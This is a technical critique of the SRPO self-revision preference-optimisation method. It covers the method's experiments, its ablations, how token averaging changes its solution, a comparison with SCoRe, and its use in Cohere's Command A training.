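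On TL;DR, SRPO did best after four revisions, and the three methods performed more similarly than on the news articles. Choi and colleagues expected this, because they attribute the lead on news to SRPO's independence from the behaviour policy μ. But the theorem doesn't cover the change of prompts from Reddit posts to news. A direct test, which the language-model experiments don't include, would keep the prompts fixed and train SRPO on two sets of answers from different sources. If SRPO's independence from μ holds for language models, the two trained models should behave much more alike than two IPO models trained on the same two sets.

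The choice of test prompts adds little uncertainty. Choi and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing 512 of the 1,024 prompts, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points at a 90% win rate. With all 1,024 prompts, it would be about 0.9 points. The overall lead is far larger than that, but the small steps between neighbouring revisions are not. These estimates don't include variation between training runs, and measuring that would require training each model more than once.

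### What did the revisions change?

Choi and colleagues show summaries of one Reddit post and two news articles. For the Reddit post, which is about caffeine supplements, SRPO's draft mentions "a vitamin with caffeine in it", and its revision gives the product's name and monthly cost. In an example about gravestone tributes in Wales, the revision adds the minister's reason for rejecting a petition. The model then returns that summary unchanged through the fifth revision, as a reviser should when no further change is worthwhile.

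DPO's revisions are word-for-word copies of its drafts in all three examples. IPO copies two of its drafts and only swaps the order of two place names in the third. This explains why their win rates don't improve with revision. Neither model learned to revise, and the prompt has no instruction to improve the example. The comparison therefore shows that training a model to revise works better than showing an untrained reviser its own draft, but not that SRPO is the best way to train one.

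The copying also suggests that the reference model tends to copy, since DPO and IPO training started from it. In theory, if the reviser's reference model mostly copies, the generator's preference for good drafts is weaker unless β is small, so setting β = 0.01 probably mattered here.

One of the printed examples mistakenly pairs an article about Welsh graves with IPO and DPO summaries of the trial of Vicky Pryce. The error is probably confined to the table of examples, because DPO's win rate was about 75%, and the baselines' win rates would have been close to zero if the evaluation had paired their summaries with the wrong articles throughout. But a mismatch on a small share of the articles would be enough to lower the baselines' scores noticeably.

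AI judges often favour longer answers, so SRPO's 90% win rate over human summaries may partly reflect a preference for length, although a longer summary can also contain more useful detail. In these examples, SRPO's first revisions have 36 to 40 words, while the human summaries have 19 to 21. Length is less likely to explain SRPO's lead over the baselines, whose summaries also have 35 to 40 words in the two examples where they summarised the right text. Three examples are too few to settle the question, and the paper doesn't report average lengths or win rates corrected for length, or use human judges to check GPT-4's choices.

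The comparison with DPO also doesn't control for computation. SRPO with five revisions writes six summaries for each article. Choi and colleagues don't test DPO with six summaries per article and a reward model that picks the best, so simply making more attempts might give some of the benefit of revision.

### How much does the adversarial part contribute?

Setting the combination weight α to 0 leaves only the joint loss, and setting it to 1 leaves only the reviser-only loss. When Choi and colleagues trained models with several values of α, α = 1 nearly matched the best result, while α = 0 did worse. Values in between gave "some boost", mainly on the news articles.

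The reviser-only loss turns out to be an ordinary IPO loss with a longer prompt. Write d for the draft. Each of its two squared terms equals

β² ( b(y⁺|d) − b(y⁻|d) − 1/(2β) )²,

with d = y⁻ in one term and d = y⁺ in the other. Apart from the factor β², this is IPO's loss on the same pair, for a prompt that contains both x and d. A developer with a working IPO program could therefore train SRPO at α = 1 without writing a new loss. It would be enough to enter each pair twice, once with the rejected answer as the draft and once with the preferred answer.

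So setting α = 1 gives an IPO model trained to revise, which is the baseline missing from the main comparison. It has no adversary, because the reviser's best response is the same whatever the generator does. It nearly ties with the best SRPO model, which suggests that most of the measured benefit comes from adding drafts to the training prompts. The joint loss, the only part that contains the generator's side of the game, seems to add a little.

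The adversary may still be useful. Both roles share a single network, so training the reviser also changes the generator, even at α = 1. If the roles had separate networks, the generator at α = 1 would remain the untrained reference, and its first drafts would not improve. The ablation therefore shows that skills learned with a draft in the prompt carry over to prompts without one, and this transfer may hide the value of training the generator directly.

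The win rate after several revisions is also a weak measure of the generator. A good reviser can produce a good final summary from a mediocre draft, so improving the draft may hardly affect the score. Comparing first drafts from models trained with different values of α would measure the generator more directly, ideally with separate networks for the generator and reviser. Using preferences with known cycles or lopsided wins would also help, since those are the cases where the adversary should change the generator's choice. Preferences between short summaries may contain few such cases.

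The poor result at α = 0 isn't a fair test of the adversary either, because the joint loss alone doesn't determine the game's solution. Choi and colleagues don't state which α they used for their main results, so those results are harder to connect to the ablation.

### The test on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult requests to a chatbot. For this test, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 53,000 ShareGPT conversations. Starting from that fine-tuned model, they compared SRPO with IPO, DPO, RPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. They ran each method for one pass over 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and this time they tuned β and the learning rate for each. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model.

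After one revision, SRPO won 56% of these comparisons. With 500 prompts the standard error is about 2.2 points, so this is probably a real advantage over Meta's model. Choi and colleagues put SRPO's lead over DPO and IPO at 4 points without revision and 6 points after one revision. They also compared SRPO's answers directly with those of the other methods:

| Opponent | SRPO's win rate, no revision | SRPO's win rate, both revise once |
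|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| RPO | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.9% |

Without revision, SRPO is clearly ahead only of SimPO. Its results against IPO and RPO are within one standard error of an even split, and its lead over DPO is less than two standard errors. The generator writes the first drafts, so this test gives little evidence that the game improves the generator. The leads in the last column are larger, but they again come from comparing a trained reviser with models that never learned to revise. A more useful test would compare SRPO's revised answers with the other methods' first drafts, which may be the best answers those methods can produce.

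The RPO and DPO results suggest that training noise matters too. RPO adds a supervised term to DPO's loss, but here the term had a weight of only 0.00001, multiplied by the same β that DPO used. If the printed weight is correct, the two methods had almost identical losses. Yet SRPO's win rate after revision was 9 points higher against DPO than against RPO. Small differences elsewhere in the table are therefore hard to interpret.

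SRPO did best after one revision on Arena-Hard, compared with four on TL;DR and five on the news articles. Choi and colleagues report that every model's win rate on Arena-Hard dropped significantly after the first revision. Pásztor and colleagues, who trained the same game online, also found that one revision gave nearly all the benefit. A developer would have to choose the number of revisions on separate prompts, because picking the best number from the test results makes the final score look slightly too high.

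### Averaging over tokens changes the solution

The Arena-Hard experiment used β = 1.3, at which the game's exact solution would stay close to the reference. The models could still change a lot because Choi and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, which keeps long answers from dominating the loss. In the reviser-only loss, the target gap becomes 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38, per token. For two answers of 300 tokens each, that is a total gap of 115, the same target gap as the original loss has at β = 0.0043.

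Averaging also changes what the loss finds. If |y'| is the length of the revision, the reviser that brings the averaged loss to zero has the form

π†(y'|y) = πref(y'|y) exp( |y'| [ p(y' ≻ y)/β + k(y) ] ),

where k(y) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the original solution, two revisions that raters like equally are multiplied by the same factor. Here the factor also depends on length. If a 100-token revision gains a factor of e¹⁰, an equally popular revision of 200 tokens gains e²⁰. Less popular revisions, for which the bracket is negative, lose more probability when they are longer.

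SRPO's two losses can still reach zero together, but the resulting policies solve the original game only if all answers have the same length. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't cover the Arena-Hard models. Averaging may still be sensible in practice. Choi and colleagues also applied it to IPO, DPO and RPO, so it doesn't by itself give SRPO an unfair advantage.

### Training a reviser on its own drafts

One possible reason for the decline after repeated revision is that SRPO's reviser is never trained on its own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) presents SCoRe, which avoids this by training online. The model attempts a maths or coding problem, then tries again with its first attempt in view. The reward depends on whether the answers are correct, with a bonus for second attempts that improve on the first.

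Choi and colleagues criticise SCoRe, a concurrent method, for letting the model ignore its draft. They leave out SCoRe's bonus, but the bonus doesn't remove the problem. Once the first attempt is fixed, its score is a constant, so the best second attempt is still the one most likely to be correct. SRPO only partly avoids this weakness.

The practical difference between SCoRe and SRPO is the feedback each needs. SCoRe has to generate new attempts throughout training and check each one, which suits problems with a known answer. SRPO can learn from existing votes on summaries or chat answers, where no program can check correctness. Their experiments cover different tasks, so the results don't show which method trains the better reviser.

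### Use in Command A

Cohere used SRPO at two stages of training Command A, first on the general instruction-following model from which all of its specialised models started. Cohere tried SLiC, IPO, DPO and SRPO at this stage and reports in *Command A* that SRPO performed best across its evaluation tasks. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The test is also not independent, because most of the work on SRPO took place at Cohere.

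Cohere used SRPO for only part of its training. It then trained separate expert models for areas such as code, safety and languages, and merged them by averaging their weights. The safety expert used IPO, which performed about as well as DPO, and the multilingual expert used DPO. The code expert used Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), which learns from reward scores.

Cohere used SRPO again in the final stage, which it calls polishing. After some supervised training, it alternated between SRPO on fixed pairs and CoPG on newly generated answers. Cohere reports that alternating made training more stable, because each phase usually corrected a loss of quality in the one before. CoPG also gives the model feedback on its own current answers, which offline SRPO does not.

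Most of the pairs for polishing didn't come from direct human votes. A reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected ones. For maths and code, Cohere paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, then removed pairs where the reward model disagreed with the label. The reward model assumes Bradley–Terry, so the data contained few cyclic preferences for SRPO to represent. Cohere also averaged log-probabilities over tokens, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to this stage either.

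Polishing as a whole had a large effect. Human annotators compared Command A with GPT-4o on about 800 prompts, before and after this stage:

| Type of prompt | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

These results come from human annotators, so they complement the AI judgments in the SRPO paper. But the gains reflect the combined effect of supervised training, SRPO and CoPG, which the human evaluation doesn't separate. Cohere also doesn't mention revising the answers before showing them to the annotators. The figures are therefore evidence that SRPO can be part of successful training for a large model, but they don't measure what its reviser adds.
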